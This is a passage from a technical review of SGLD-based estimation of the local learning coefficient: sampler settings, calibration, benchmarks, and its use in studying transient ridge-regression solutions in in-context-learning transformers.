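The derivation from the free energy sets $n\beta = n/\log n$, which is about 72,000 for a million samples. Hoogland and colleagues found this impractical. A large $n\beta$ multiplies the gradient, so keeping the update stable requires a smaller step size and therefore longer chains. Noise from the choice of batch also grows relative to the injected noise, so batches need to be larger. Hoogland and colleagues instead replaced $n$ in the formula with the batch size, which gives about 148 for batches of 1,024. Carroll and colleagues used a lower value, 30.

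A low $n\beta$ makes the measurement coarser. At $n\beta = 30$, each fully constrained direction raises the average sampled loss by $1/60$, or about 0.017. The minimum loss gap between the ridge and memorizing solutions, calculated earlier, is 0.01 for $M = 50$. The sampler therefore allows increases in loss larger than this minimum gap, whereas the LLC is defined in the limit as the allowed increase goes to zero. The theorem behind the estimator also requires $n\beta$ to grow with $n$, so it does not cover a fixed value of 30.

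Hoogland and colleagues advise making $\gamma$ as small as possible without letting chains move to a better optimum nearby. If $\gamma$ is too large, the sampled parameters follow the Gaussian penalty and hardly respond to the loss. Ji and colleagues had both problems with the billion-parameter language model Pythia-1B. Under standard localization, the samples moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When they made localization strong enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected only the penalty.

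According to Lau and colleagues, the step size $\eta$ matters most for accuracy. Too small a value gives underestimates because the chain ends before it has spread out, and too large a value gives overestimates or numerical overflow. To check the step size, they suggest computing how often an exact version of the sampler, which rejects faulty steps, would accept the proposed ones. An average acceptance rate of 0.9 to 0.95 indicates a good step size. If the rate is lower, the step size should be reduced, although their appendix mistakenly reverses this adjustment.

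Batch size seems to matter less. Hoogland and colleagues saw a negligible effect among the sizes they tried with their regression transformer. The size of the dataset from which they drew the batches also stopped mattering above a threshold. Averaging several chains reduces random error but does not correct a bias that all the chains share, such as the bias from stopping too early.

### The published settings

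The table below compares the settings that Carroll and colleagues used for the networks in the main study with those that Hoogland and colleagues used for an earlier regression transformer with about 50,000 parameters. Hoogland and colleagues report $n\beta$ and $\gamma$ multiplied by half the step size, and the table lists them without that factor.

| Setting | Carroll and colleagues | Hoogland and colleagues |
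|---|---|---|
| Chains | 8 | 10 |
| Steps per chain | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Steps discarded as burn-in | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| Inverse temperature $n\beta$ | 30 | about 67 |
| Step size $\eta$ | 0.00005 | 0.0003 |
| Localization strength $\gamma$ | 0.01 | about 67 |
| Batch size | 1,024 | 1,024 |

With Carroll and colleagues' settings, one estimate averages 12,000 recorded losses and takes 32,000 gradient steps, about a fifth of the 150,000 in a training run with the same batch size.

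The two values of $\gamma$ differ by a factor of more than 6,000, and the nominal cut-offs are 0.00033 and 1. The practical difference is smaller, because the bowl formula assumes the chain has run long enough to reach its final spread. In a direction with curvature $\mu$, the variance takes about $1/(\eta(n\beta\mu+\gamma))$ steps to reach 63% of its final value. With Carroll and colleagues' settings, that is 667 steps for $\mu = 1$, half a million for $\mu = 0.001$, and two million in a completely flat direction.

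A chain of 4,000 steps therefore ends long before the localization term has any noticeable effect. In the three-direction example, the published schedule would give about 0.50 instead of 0.89, because only the steepest direction has time to contribute. A direction adds 1/4 to the estimate when its curvature is about 0.14, more than 400 times the nominal cut-off. Chain length limits how far the samples spread in this study, whereas $\gamma$ limits the spread in the earlier one, where the flat directions settle within a few hundred steps. Rerunning the main study's estimates with much longer chains should give higher values, at least if the loss is roughly quadratic.

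Even these short chains move far relative to the size of the weights. In a direction where the loss is flat, the noise alone produces a standard deviation of about 0.45 after 4,000 steps. Carroll and colleagues initialized their networks with the default settings of the software library PyTorch, which give a linear layer with 512 inputs initial weights between −0.044 and 0.044. The sampler therefore moves weights in flat directions by around ten times the largest initial value, much as Ji and colleagues saw in Pythia-1B.

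### Calibration and visible failures

With no known answer to calibrate against, researchers look for a range in which the estimate does not change with the step size. The bowl shows why such a range can exist. Write $a = n\beta\mu+\gamma$ for one direction. With a finite step size and exact gradients, the long-run variance is

$$\frac{1}{a\,(1-\eta a/4)}$$

instead of $1/a$. The direction's contribution is therefore too large by the factor $1/(1-\eta a/4)$. It doubles at $\eta a = 2$ and grows without limit as $\eta a$ approaches 4. At the other extreme, a very small $\eta$ leaves the chain too short to reach its final spread, and the estimate is too low. If most of the relevant directions avoid both problems, the estimate forms a plateau between the two.

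Carroll and colleagues looked for this plateau by sweeping over a grid of step sizes and inverse temperatures for selected training runs and checkpoints. Each chain in the sweep had 500 burn-in steps and 1,000 recorded steps. Among the settings with a plateau, they chose the largest $n\beta$, to get as close as possible to $n/\log n$, and then the largest step size, to keep the chains short. They used the same settings at every checkpoint so that the estimates would be comparable. Hoogland and colleagues recommend including early checkpoints when checking settings, because settings that work at the end of training can make chains diverge earlier on.

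A plateau shows only that a moderately larger step size brings few new directions into the count. There may still be many flatter directions that a chain of the same length would miss at any stable step size.

After the sweep, researchers inspect loss traces, which plot the batch loss against the number of sampling steps. A healthy trace starts at the checkpoint's loss, climbs as the parameters spread out, and levels off. Burn-in should end where the trace becomes flat. Lau and colleagues warn that even a slight upward slope can indicate that the coefficient is significantly underestimated.

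Two of the three visible sampling failures that Hoogland and colleagues illustrate are divergence and failure to converge. If the gradient term is too large, the chain diverges, so the loss explodes and the estimate becomes enormous or NaN. A smaller step size or a smaller $n\beta$ fixes this. If the step size is too small, the chain does not converge, and the trace is still climbing when it ends. The chain then needs larger steps or more of them.

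The third failure is an escape, in which the trace drops because the chain has found parameters with a lower loss than the checkpoint. The estimate can then be negative, which is impossible for an LLC. A larger $\gamma$, a smaller step size or a shorter chain can prevent this, but the chain may then explore too little. Escape is a particular concern at a checkpoint near the ridge solution, because training later reaches parameters with a lower training loss.

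### Checks against known answers

The main test of the estimator uses deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several weight matrices in turn, with nothing nonlinear between them. The output depends only on the product of the matrices, and many different sets of matrices have the same product, so the minima are degenerate. The two-weight network with output $abx$ in the previous section is the smallest example. In 2024, Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the lowest LLC among the optimal parameters of a deep linear network.

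Lau and colleagues tested SGLD on randomly generated networks with up to 100 million parameters and found estimates close to the formula's values. They retuned the sampler for each size range, lowering the step size from $5\times10^{-7}$ for the smallest networks to $2\times10^{-8}$ for the largest. Their comparison is limited because the formula gives the minimum LLC over all optimal parameters, which is only a lower bound on the true LLC at a randomly chosen optimum.

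Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, removed this weakness by constructing two sets of optimal parameters whose own LLCs they could compute. The first set contains the most degenerate optima, where Aoyagi's formula applies exactly, in networks of roughly 100,000, 1 million, 10 million and 100 million parameters. The second contains more typical, less degenerate optima. Computing the LLC there requires solving a series of integer optimization problems, which limited them to networks of about 10,000 parameters. They ran each chain for 50,000 steps and discarded 90% of them.

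One study compared SGLD with four other samplers. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD adapt each parameter's step size to its recent gradients, SGHMC adds momentum, and SGNHT adds a variable that regulates the noise. Every sampler reached an average error near zero at some step size. For plain SGLD in the 10-million-parameter class, though, a significant fraction of the chains diverged at those step sizes. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD were accurate over a wider range of step sizes.

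The errors also depended on the type of minimum. SGLD's estimates were accurate at the typical optima but consistently too low at the most degenerate ones, and larger steps mainly caused more numerical failures. The adaptive samplers' estimates were systematically too high at the typical optima, which Hitchcock and Hoogland cannot explain.

For the transient ridge account, which of two LLCs is larger matters more than their exact values. Hitchcock and Hoogland also measured how often a pair of estimates was in the same order as the true values. The adaptive samplers again did better over a wider range of step sizes in the larger networks, and they began to order pairs correctly at step sizes too small to give accurate values. Some later work on transformers, including *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), uses adaptive sampling, but the main study of transient ridge used plain SGLD.

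Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues supply exact values for a very different kind of model. They built networks that reuse one matrix in every layer and raise the signals to a fixed power between layers, with only two free parameters in total. For squared signals, their algorithm and SGLD gave these results:

| Layers | Exact LLC | SGLD estimate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
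| 2 | 0.250 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

Every estimate is too low, and the error grows as the minimum becomes more degenerate. The five estimates are in the right order, but they span a factor of more than 100, while the exact values span a factor of 31. If the same bias affects transformers, it would exaggerate the difference between simple and complex solutions without reversing it.

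SGLD estimates can put the coefficients in the wrong order, though. With two layers, the exact LLC is 0.188 for cubed signals and 0.150 for fourth powers, but SGLD gave 0.081 and 0.093, respectively.

Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues used the same settings throughout and note that the estimator is sensitive to them. Their chains also ran for only 10,000 steps. With $\eta = 0.00001$ and $\gamma = 1$, the spread along a flat direction takes about 100,000 steps to approach its final value. The short chains therefore probably caused some of the error, and better settings might reduce it.

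The estimator's success on deep linear networks does not guarantee accurate estimates for transformers. Hitchcock and Hoogland note that deep linear networks lack some forms of degeneracy that other models can have. Their LLC is half the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of optimal parameters. In other models, it can be lower, as with the quartic directions above, and nobody has tested the estimator on such minima in a large model. Existing convergence theorems do not fill this gap, because they limit how fast the gradient may grow far from a minimum, and even deep linear networks exceed that limit when they have more than one layer. We do not yet know why SGLD works as well as it does on these networks.

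The benchmarks also use easier starting points. Hitchcock and Hoogland started their chains at exact minima of the expected loss, in networks that could represent the true function perfectly. A checkpoint near the ridge solution need not meet either condition. They also used an $n\beta$ of about 72,000, compared with 30 in the main study. Their test on a language model could only compare how stable the samplers' estimates were, because nobody knows the true LLCs there. The true LLCs of the ridge and memorizing solutions are also unknown, so no one has yet checked directly whether the estimator ranks the two correctly.

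## Estimating it along a whole training run

An error in the estimator matters less if it is the same at every checkpoint, because it cancels when researchers compare checkpoints. This is one reason to estimate the LLC at many points in a run and track how it changes. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2025), the current version of their 2024 paper, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues used this method on a regression transformer that never sees the same task twice. Carroll and colleagues then applied it to networks with fixed task sets.

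### From checkpoints to a curve

A network changes quickly at the start of training and slowly later on. Evenly spaced checkpoints are therefore too sparse early in the run, while logarithmically spaced ones, where each step number is a fixed multiple of the one before, are too sparse late in the run. Both studies combine the two. Hoogland and colleagues saved 190 checkpoints over 500,000 steps, 100 evenly spaced and 90 logarithmically spaced. If they had used only the evenly spaced ones, which were about 5,000 steps apart, they would have missed the first stage of training, which lasted 1,000 steps. The logarithmic checkpoints were each about 16% later than the last, so only about six of them fell in the fourth stage, from step 126,000 to step 320,000. The main study saved checkpoints much more often, using both a fixed interval of 100 steps and logarithmic spacing of about 1.2%. Even so,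 the curve can't show a change that begins and ends between two checkpoints.

Checkpoint spacing can affect results that pool all the checkpoints, though it does not affect any single LLC estimate. Carroll and colleagues saw this effect in principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the networks' predictions vary most. Logarithmically spaced checkpoints gave nearly the same picture as the full set, while evenly spaced ones gave a fairly different one.

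Both studies also kept the sampler settings fixed along the curve to make the estimates comparable. The comparison is still imperfect because the curvature of the loss changes during training. In the quadratic bowl of the previous section, with $n\beta = 30$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, a direction whose curvature grows from 0.0001 to 0.001 raises the estimate from 0.115 to 0.375, even though the direction stays quadratic and the exact LLC does not change. The same settings may also suit some checkpoints better than others. In the main study, the chains at the final checkpoints of runs with few tasks had not fully converged, which Carroll and colleagues accepted in order to keep the estimates comparable.

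The sampler's random noise is another source of scatter. Hoogland and colleagues reset the random seed before each estimate, so every checkpoint received the same sequence of noise and the same batches. This made the curve smoother without changing its overall shape, though the difference was barely noticeable except near the end of training. Estimates repeated with different sampler seeds had a standard deviation of 4.2, averaged over the run. With independent noise, the difference between two estimates would have a standard deviation of about 5.9. If shared noise gave their errors a correlation of 0.9, that would fall to about 1.9. Shared noise makes changes easier to see, but it also makes the curve look more accurate than it is, because the same noise sequence can shift many neighbouring estimates in the same direction.

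### Smoothing and plateaus

To divide a run into stages, Hoogland and colleagues look for plateaus, where the estimate briefly stops changing. They first fit a smooth curve through the estimates with a Gaussian process, a statistical method for interpolating noisy data. They then compute its slope with respect to the logarithm of the training step $t$:

$$\frac{d\hat\lambda}{d\log t} = t\,\frac{d\hat\lambda}{dt}.$$

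The factor $t$ compensates for the way change slows over training. In the regression run, the estimate rose by 149 in the second stage and fell by 44 in the fourth. The rise was about 17 times as fast as the fall per step, but the two rates were similar per unit of $\log t$, at about 40 and 47. If the slope were measured per step, the cut-off for "nearly flat" would have to be very small, or much of late training would count as one long plateau.

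At a peak or a trough, the slope crosses zero and the boundary is easy to find. At a pause in a longer rise or fall, the slope may never reach zero, so the method accepts a point where the absolute slope has a local minimum below a chosen tolerance. The number of stages therefore depends on the tolerance, the checkpoint spacing and the amount of smoothing. Too much smoothing can erase a short spike, and too little can turn noise into extra plateaus. In three of five runs of a small language model that the same researchers studied, the procedure split the last stage in two. Late estimates in the main language run were so noisy that the researchers drew no conclusions from possible subdivisions there.

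Before locating the turning point, Carroll and colleagues smoothed the loss curves with a Gaussian kernel with a standard deviation of 20. If the unit is checkpoints, this is about 1,000 steps near the turning point for $M = 64$. Smoothing can shift a minimum when the loss falls and rises at different rates, so a small gap between a turning point and a change in the LLC estimate may not be meaningful.

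### The cost of a curve

With the settings that Hoogland and colleagues used, computing a curve of 190 estimates takes 9.5 million gradient steps and processes 76 times as many sequences as the training run itself. They report up to 72 hours of processor time per run, and found that the computation required grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

In the main study, estimating the LLC at all 2,203 checkpoints would take 70 million gradient steps, 470 times as many as training. Yet Carroll and colleagues report about one hour of TPU time (on Google's specialized processors) for each run's estimates, compared with three to four hours for training. If a sampling step took as long as a training step, one hour would be enough for only one or two estimates. Either their sampling steps were much faster, or they estimated the LLC at only a fraction of the saved checkpoints, in which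 case their LLC curves are coarser than 2,203 checkpoints would allow.

### A run with unlimited tasks

The baseline for reading these curves is a network with no fixed set of tasks to memorize. Hoogland and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with 51,717 parameters on a smaller version of the regression problem, with tasks of four numbers and eight examples per sequence. Every sequence had a freshly drawn task, so ridge regression was the best possible predictor throughout. The LLC estimate nevertheless rose and fell:

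| Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC estimate | Main change in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Learns the best prediction that ignores the context |
| 1,000 to 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns to use the examples in the context |
| 40,000 to 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; many weights near the output shrink to zero |
| 126,000 to 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The shrinkage spreads to earlier layers |
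| 320,000 to 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | No significant change found |

In the first stage, the network learns to predict approximately zero, the best guess without examples. Networks trained on a fixed set of tasks go through a similar stage. Hoogland and colleagues trained such networks on sets of between 16 and about a million tasks, and early in training the networks' predictions were closer to those of the average task than to zero. These networks are only roughly comparable because they were trained with a higher maximum learning rate and, by mistake, lacked one of the usual matrices.

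The second stage produces in-context learning. At first the network improves at early positions in the sequence and temporarily gets worse at later ones. By about step 23,000 it has stopped improving at the later positions but continues to improve at the early ones. This stage accounts for most of the total rise in the LLC estimate. There is no set of tasks to memorize, so a rising estimate is not in itself a sign of memorization.

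During the next two stages, the loss on typical sequences kept falling, but the network got worse on inputs with more than about three times the usual variance. Carroll and colleagues describe this as a loss of performance on very large tasks, but in the original tests the network got worse on large inputs and kept improving on large tasks. Either way, the network specialized in its training distribution while its LLC estimate fell by 56, about a third of its earlier rise.

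As with grokking, the leading terms of the free energy formula do not explain these two stages, because the later parameters have both a lower loss and a lower LLC estimate. Hoogland and colleagues say that fully explaining the falling stages in theory is an open problem.

Two of the four boundaries, at steps 1,000 and 126,000, are pauses, so they depend on the tolerance. The peak at step 40,000 is much clearer. The rise of 3.56 after step 320,000 is less certain because it is smaller than the standard deviation between sampler seeds. It may also depend on the choice of loss. The researchers compared their usual loss with a proper log-likelihood version at eight checkpoints. The estimates kept the same order and nearly the same values, except that the usual loss gave a higher estimate at the final checkpoint.

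### Why the estimate may fall

The most visible internal change during the falling stages is a collapse of weights in layer normalization. This operation rescales a vector of activations before the next part of the network reads it. For a vector $z$ with 64 entries, the output at entry $i$ is

$$a_i\,\frac{z_i-\bar z}{s} + b_i,$$

where $\bar z$ is the mean of the entries, $s$ is essentially their standard deviation, and $a_i$ and $b_i$ are learned parameters. A matrix then multiplies the result.

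If $a_i$ reaches zero, entry $i$ no longer passes on any information about the input, and column $i$ of the matrix matters only through its product with $b_i$. If $b_i$ is also zero, the column's weights can take any value without changing the output, so they add nothing to the LLC. Before the first attention layer, each column contains 192 weights. If these had all been fully constrained quadratic directions, one complete collapse would lower the LLC by about 95, more than the whole measured fall. Most of them must have contributed much less, because the estimate never rose more than about 170 above its starting value.

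In the final normalization layer, a large fraction of the weights go to zero, and the network's prediction comes to depend on a handful of the 64 entries. Many of the earlier weights that feed the other entries then have little effect. In some other layers, the weights become small without reaching zero. The argument about the exact LLC requires complete collapse, but the estimate can fall without it. If $a_i$ shrinks from 1 to 0.1, the loss has 100 times less curvature in the directions of column $i$. Under the settings for this network, the bowl formula gives a direction with curvature 10 a contribution of 0.45 before the shrinkage and 0.045 after it. Part of the measured fall could come from changes in curvature that leave the exact LLC the same.

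Hoogland and colleagues trained without weight decay (a penalty that shrinks weights) or any other explicit regularization, so the collapse must come from the architecture and the optimizer. They conjecture that the collapse explains part of the fall in the estimate, but they have not shown that it causes any of it. Other parts of the network also became simpler. The matrix that encodes the inputs and targets nearly lost one of its five dimensions, and some attention heads settled into patterns that hardly depended on the content of the sequence. To separate these effects from a change of solution, Carroll and colleagues suggest preventing the collapse in future experiments.

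### Repeat runs and a comparison with curvature

Four further runs with different starting parameters and batch orders went through the same five stages. The curves varied little between the five runs, though somewhat more late in training, so the long fall is unlikely to be an accident of one run. But all five runs used the same architecture and learning-rate schedule, so the stages might come at different steps under other conditions.

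Hoogland and colleagues also compared the LLC estimate with the largest eigenvalues and the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss in different directions, and the trace is their sum. Early in the second stage, these statistics and the LLC estimate rose together. From about step 20,000 the Hessian statistics fell while the LLC estimate kept rising, and from about step 120,000 they rose while the LLC estimate fell. The Hessian statistics revealed only one of the four stage boundaries.

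The LLC curve therefore reflects more than the steepest directions, but given this comparison, moderate curvatures could still influence it. The estimator is most sensitive to directions near its cut-off, and these barely affect the trace or the largest eigenvalues. A stricter test would put all the eigenvalues into the bowl formula and compare the result with the LLC estimate at each checkpoint.

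### Comparing a curve with the baseline

Since the LLC estimate can fall by a third with no contest between ridge regression and memorization, the direction of a curve at finite $M$ is not enough to test the account. The more useful quantity is its distance from the unlimited-task curve at the same step:

$$\hat\lambda_M(t) - \hat\lambda_\infty(t).$$

Suppose the estimate for a network with a fixed task set falls from 100 to 90 while the baseline falls from 100 to 60. Judged by its own curve, the network has become simpler, but its estimate has risen by 30 relative to the baseline. A move to a more complex memorizing solution could produce this difference even though the curve never rises.

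The baseline has to come from the same experiment. The main study's networks have about 50 times as many parameters as the network Hoogland and colleagues trained, and the sampler settings and learning rate schedules also differ. The smaller network's learning rate rose for 250,000 steps and then fell, whereas the larger networks' rate rose for 50,000 steps and then stayed constant. Carroll and colleagues therefore use their own unlimited-task run, which has the same starting parameters and training schedule as their other runs.

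Subtracting the baseline works best if the collapse happens at the same time in both runs. In the fourth stage of the smaller network, the estimate fell by about 47 per unit of $\log t$. If a second network went through the same collapse 20% later, its estimate would be about 9 above the baseline during the fall, even if it had memorized nothing. Several unlimited-task runs with different seeds would show how much the timing varies by chance, but training on a fixed task set might also shift the collapse systematically. A gap that persists after both curves level off would be harder to explain by timing alone.

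## Results for models that pass through ridge regression

Carroll and colleagues trained 23 networks on fixed sets of between 1 and 32,768 tasks, and one on unlimited tasks as the baseline. All 24 use the same two-layer transformer, with four attention heads and activation vectors of 512 numbers, the same random seed and no weight decay. The runs are easy to compare because they differ mainly in the number of tasks. But with a single seed, we can't tell how much the results would change with other starting parameters or another draw of tasks. The task sets are also nested, so any peculiarity in the first 16 tasks carries over into every larger set.

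### Behaviour at each task diversity

| Task diversity $M$ | New-task loss during training | Predictions at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Lowest within the first 40 steps | Close to dMMSE |
| 6 and 8 | Dips partway toward the loss of ridge regression, then rises | Close to dMMSE |
| 16 to 128 | Falls toward the loss of ridge regression, then rises to that of dMMSE | Close to dMMSE |
| 182 and 256 | Falls toward the loss of ridge regression, then rises partway | Between the two |
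| 362 and above | Falls toward the loss of ridge regression, with no large rise | Close to ridge regression |

On new tasks, a network that always predicts zero has an expected squared error of 8, apart from noise. If it instead applies a single stored task $t_1$ to everything, the error is $8 + \lVert t_1\rVert^2$, or about 16 for a typical task. Learning one task therefore makes predictions on new tasks worse almost from the start, which explains the first row.

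The task diversity threshold, above which fully trained networks stay near the ridge solution, lies between 128 and 362 in this study, depending on how one counts the two intermediate runs. The training loss of those two runs was still falling slowly at step 150,000, so they may have been approaching dMMSE.

Carroll and colleagues report the turning point of every run. The last column below gives the sum of the learning rates over all steps up to that point, calculated from their published schedule.

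| $M$ | Turning point (step) | Sum of learning rates |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | 0.20 |
| 32 | 3,180 | 0.30 |
| 46 | 3,300 | 0.33 |
| 64 | 9,200 | 2.5 |
| 128 | 14,700 | 6.5 |
| 256 | 29,700 | 26 |
| 362 | 28,300 | 24 |
| 724 | 39,900 | 48 |
| 1,024 | 145,300 | 361 |

As the free energy account predicts, the turning point comes later as $M$ grows, though unevenly. Going from 16 to 46 tasks delays it by only 730 steps, while going from 46 to 64 almost triples the step at which it occurs. The learning rate was still rising at every turning point up to $M = 724$, so a later step could change the parameters more than an earlier one. When $M$ quadruples from 64 to 256, the turning point comes 3.2 times as late in steps but about 10 times as late in summed learning rate, so whether the delay grows faster than the number of tasks depends on the measure.

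The networks just above the threshold may also have specialized slightly. For $M$ between 362 and 724, the new-task loss was lowest between steps 28,300 and 39,900, so it was at least slightly higher by the end. But small fluctuations can determine where the minimum falls on a nearly flat curve. For $M = 1{,}024$ and above, the minimum came in the last 12,000 steps.

Carroll and colleagues also tracked how predictions on the old tasks change, which new-task loss does not show. They ran every checkpoint on the same 512 sequences, all generated from a task that belongs to every training set. Each checkpoint makes 16 predictions per sequence, so its predictions form a point with 8,192 coordinates. They applied principal component analysis to the points from all runs together, a method they call joint trajectory PCA, and plotted each run as a path along the two directions with the most variation.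 They chose these directions without using the two ideal predictors, which they added to the plot afterward.

The second direction separates dMMSE from ridge regression, mostly through the predictions at positions three to five. At low $M$, the paths lead straight to dMMSE. As $M$ grows toward the threshold, they bend more and more toward ridge regression before turning to dMMSE. Above the threshold, they go to ridge regression and stay there.

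Such plots can mislead because principal component analysis of a pure random walk gives smooth waves, and plotting one wave against another produces curves with meaningless turns. Carroll and colleagues trust the turns in their plot only because the new-task loss, measured on different sequences, turns at the same steps. The two directions also cover just 27.5% of the variation, so checkpoints that look close on the plot may be far apart in the full space. The distances to the two predictors, which they computed in the full space, are therefore better evidence of what each network approximates.

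### Comparing fully trained networks

The free energy account holds only if the memorizing solution has the lower loss at every $M$ and the higher LLC once transience begins. Carroll and colleagues first tested this on the final checkpoints. They found that the gap between the losses of the two ideal predictors shrinks as $M$ grows. The trained networks' loss was close to that of dMMSE below the threshold and to that of ridge regression above it.

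The gap is much larger than the minimum of $0.5/M$ calculated earlier, which counts only the first position. After $j$ examples, with $j$ below 8, ridge regression has no information about $8-j$ of the eight directions, so its expected squared error is at least $8-j$. For dMMSE, one can bound the chance that noise makes one stored task look like another. Averaged over random task sets, its squared error is at most

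$$\frac{M-1}{4}\;\mathbb{E}\left[s\left(1+\frac{s}{4\sigma^2}\right)^{-j/2}\right],$$

where $s$ is the squared distance between two randomly drawn tasks. With 128 tasks and four examples, this is about 0.59, compared with at least 4 for ridge regression. Averaging over all 16 positions gives a loss gap of at least 1.0 for $M = 32$, 0.70 for $M = 128$ and 0.48 for $M = 362$. The noise variance is only 0.125, so memorization would still lower the loss substantially at the threshold.

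Carroll and colleagues used the final LLC estimate for the unlimited-task network as the LLC of the ridge solution. The networks with high $M$ converge to the same value. Among the networks that memorize, the estimate is below the ridge value at low $M$, rises with $M$, and crosses the ridge value around the values of $M$ where transience begins. This crossing is the strongest result in favour of the account, because the two LLCs could have crossed somewhere else or not at all. Carroll and colleagues publish these estimates only as plots, so the comparison uses only their order and trend.

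Above $M = 32$, however, the estimate for the memorizing networks unexpectedly levels off. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these networks may approximate dMMSE incompletely. If the true LLC also levels off, the account loses one of its two reasons for a later switch at larger $M$, leaving only the shrinking loss gap. The loss gap is at most roughly 2 at $M = 32$, so it shrinks by a factor of about three at most by $M = 128$. With a constant LLC gap, the crossover would come at most slightly more than three times as late as at $M = 32$. The turning point came 4.6 times as late in steps and 21 times as late in summed learning rate. This does not refute the account, since nobody knows how training converts into samples.

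The ridge value also only approximates the LLC of the solution that the networks pass through. It comes from step 150,000, after a general decline in the LLC estimates, while the networks with 16 to 46 tasks leave ridge around step 3,000. If the transient solution has a higher LLC than the final one, the true crossing lies at a larger $M$. The formula also compares both solutions on sequences from the same $M$ tasks, whereas the estimate for the unlimited-task network presumably uses sequences from unlimited tasks. The same parameters can have different LLCs on the two kinds of data.

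### Following the estimate within each run

In the second test, Carroll and colleagues apply the estimator to checkpoints throughout each run. This is the only test of the transient solution itself. They present it in an appendix, as a way to explore which solutions govern training. Their main analysis assumes that the solutions at the end of the runs do. An intermediate set of parameters might instead govern the approach to ridge regression and lose its influence later. They can't find such parameters directly, but a change of solution might show up in the LLC curve.

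Except at very small $M$, the curves broadly resemble the unlimited-task baseline. They have an early plateau, probably while the network makes predictions that ignore the context, and they all decline late in training. At high $M$, they follow the baseline to the end.

For some of the smaller values of $M$ that show transience, the estimate spikes around the turning point. Carroll and colleagues interpret this as a move from a simple early version of the ridge solution to a more complex early version of the memorizing solution. The spike fits the prediction well, and the general course of learning does not explain it, because the baseline has no such spike.

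For larger $M$ below the threshold, the spike is weaker or absent. The estimate still stays above the baseline to the end of the run, but it does not clearly rise at the switch. The turning points of these runs fall close to or within the general decline, which may hide a rise, or there may be no distinct rise. The curves are consistent with both explanations, so the within-run evidence supports the account at the lower end of the transient range and is inconclusive at the upper end.

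Even the clear spikes have more than one possible cause. The account predicts that the coefficient rises to a new level, but in a spike it also falls again. The general decline could explain the fall. Alternatively, the network may briefly contain the machinery for both methods, so that the loss constrains more of its parameters than either method needs alone.

The sampler could also exaggerate the rise if chains escape toward the memorizing solution before the switch. At $M = 32$ the loss gap is at least 1.0 and the inverse temperature is 30, so a chain that reached the memorizing solution would give an estimate at least 30 below that solution's own LLC. A partial drift would lower the estimate before the turning point by less, but it would still make the later rise look larger.

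### Smaller networks and later work

Carroll and colleagues repeated the experiment with three smaller two-layer transformers. One has activation vectors of 256 numbers and four heads. The other two have vectors of 128 numbers, one with a single head and the other with four. Most of the parameters are in square matrices, so the smallest networks have roughly a sixteenth as many as the main one. In all three, the turning point comes later as $M$ grows, and the final LLC estimates follow a similar pattern. The threshold is slightly lower in smaller networks. The LLC curves within the runs differ in small ways that Carroll and colleagues do not explain.

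These runs make it less likely that the main result depends on one network size. Repeated runs of the same network with different seeds and task sets are still needed to show how much the spikes and the crossing vary by chance.

As of December 2026, no other group appears to have published LLC measurements for transient ridge. Wurgaft and colleagues also used nested task sets and reproduced the behaviour, but they measured complexity by compressing the code and data of the ideal predictors. They object that the LLC depends on the architecture, so nobody can estimate it for an ideal predictor. Their measure avoids this problem but does not account for how hard each method is for a transformer to implement, a limitation they acknowledge. LLC research has meanwhile moved to larger models. Ji and colleagues cite applications to language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a 9-billion-parameter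 reward model, which scores the outputs of other models.

### Whether the networks perform ridge regression

The name "ridge" describes only the predictions of the transient solution, so the network could be computing something else.

Turnbull and Simon offer a specific alternative. They study learners with fixed internal features, which learn polynomials of increasing degree as they see more data. At the stage where such a learner does best on new tasks, it has approximately the estimate

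$$\hat t = \frac{1}{j+D+1}\sum_{i=1}^{j} y_i x_i,$$

written for $j$ examples with inputs of unit variance. This multiplies each input by its target and adds up the results, without the matrix inverse in the ridge formula. It approaches ridge regression when the context is very long compared with the number of dimensions.

With 15 examples in eight dimensions, the polynomial recovers on average $15/24$, or 62.5%, of the true task, leaving a squared error of about 3, while ridge regression has an error of at most about 0.17. Adding a polynomial term that Turnbull and Simon conjecture transformers often learn early raises the recovered share to about 84% and lowers the error to about 1.3. Panwar and colleagues found that the new-task loss of their transformers fell until it matched that of ridge regression, so those networks must compute something considerably more accurate than either polynomial.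 The simple polynomial therefore does not describe the transient solution in a transformer, though that solution may still be an unfinished version of the memorizing one.

Wurgaft and colleagues compared transformers with both ideal predictors throughout training. They modelled each network's output as an average of the two predictions, weighted by a formula with three fitted parameters. In regression, this explained on average 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions. The fit supports the choice of these two predictors, at least on sequences from old tasks, where they tested the formula. It also suggests that a network can stay between the two for some time. If so, the LLC estimate at such a checkpoint describes a mixture rather than either solution.

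Behavior on unusual inputs gives more reason to doubt that these transformers implement ridge regression. The unlimited-task network of Hoogland and colleagues got worse on very large inputs late in training, which an exact implementation of ridge regression would not do. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* reports that an attacker can make a transformer give a chosen output by altering the examples in the context. This alone is not evidence against ridge regression, because the ridge prediction is linear in every $y$ value, so an attacker can usually force any output by changing just one. But the transformers became much more robust after training on such attacks, so training can move them away from whatever method made them vulnerable.

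*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) describes transformers trained on task vectors within 45 degrees of a central direction. Early in training, they performed about as well as a transformer whose inputs contained only the component along that direction. Later they learned to use the other directions too. Both solutions seem to be specialized to the training range, and the first one is transient. A simpler solution can thus come first without being general, which is consistent with a trade-off between loss and complexity. Transience is therefore not evidence that a model has learned ridge regression unless its predictions are also compared directly with those of ridge regression.

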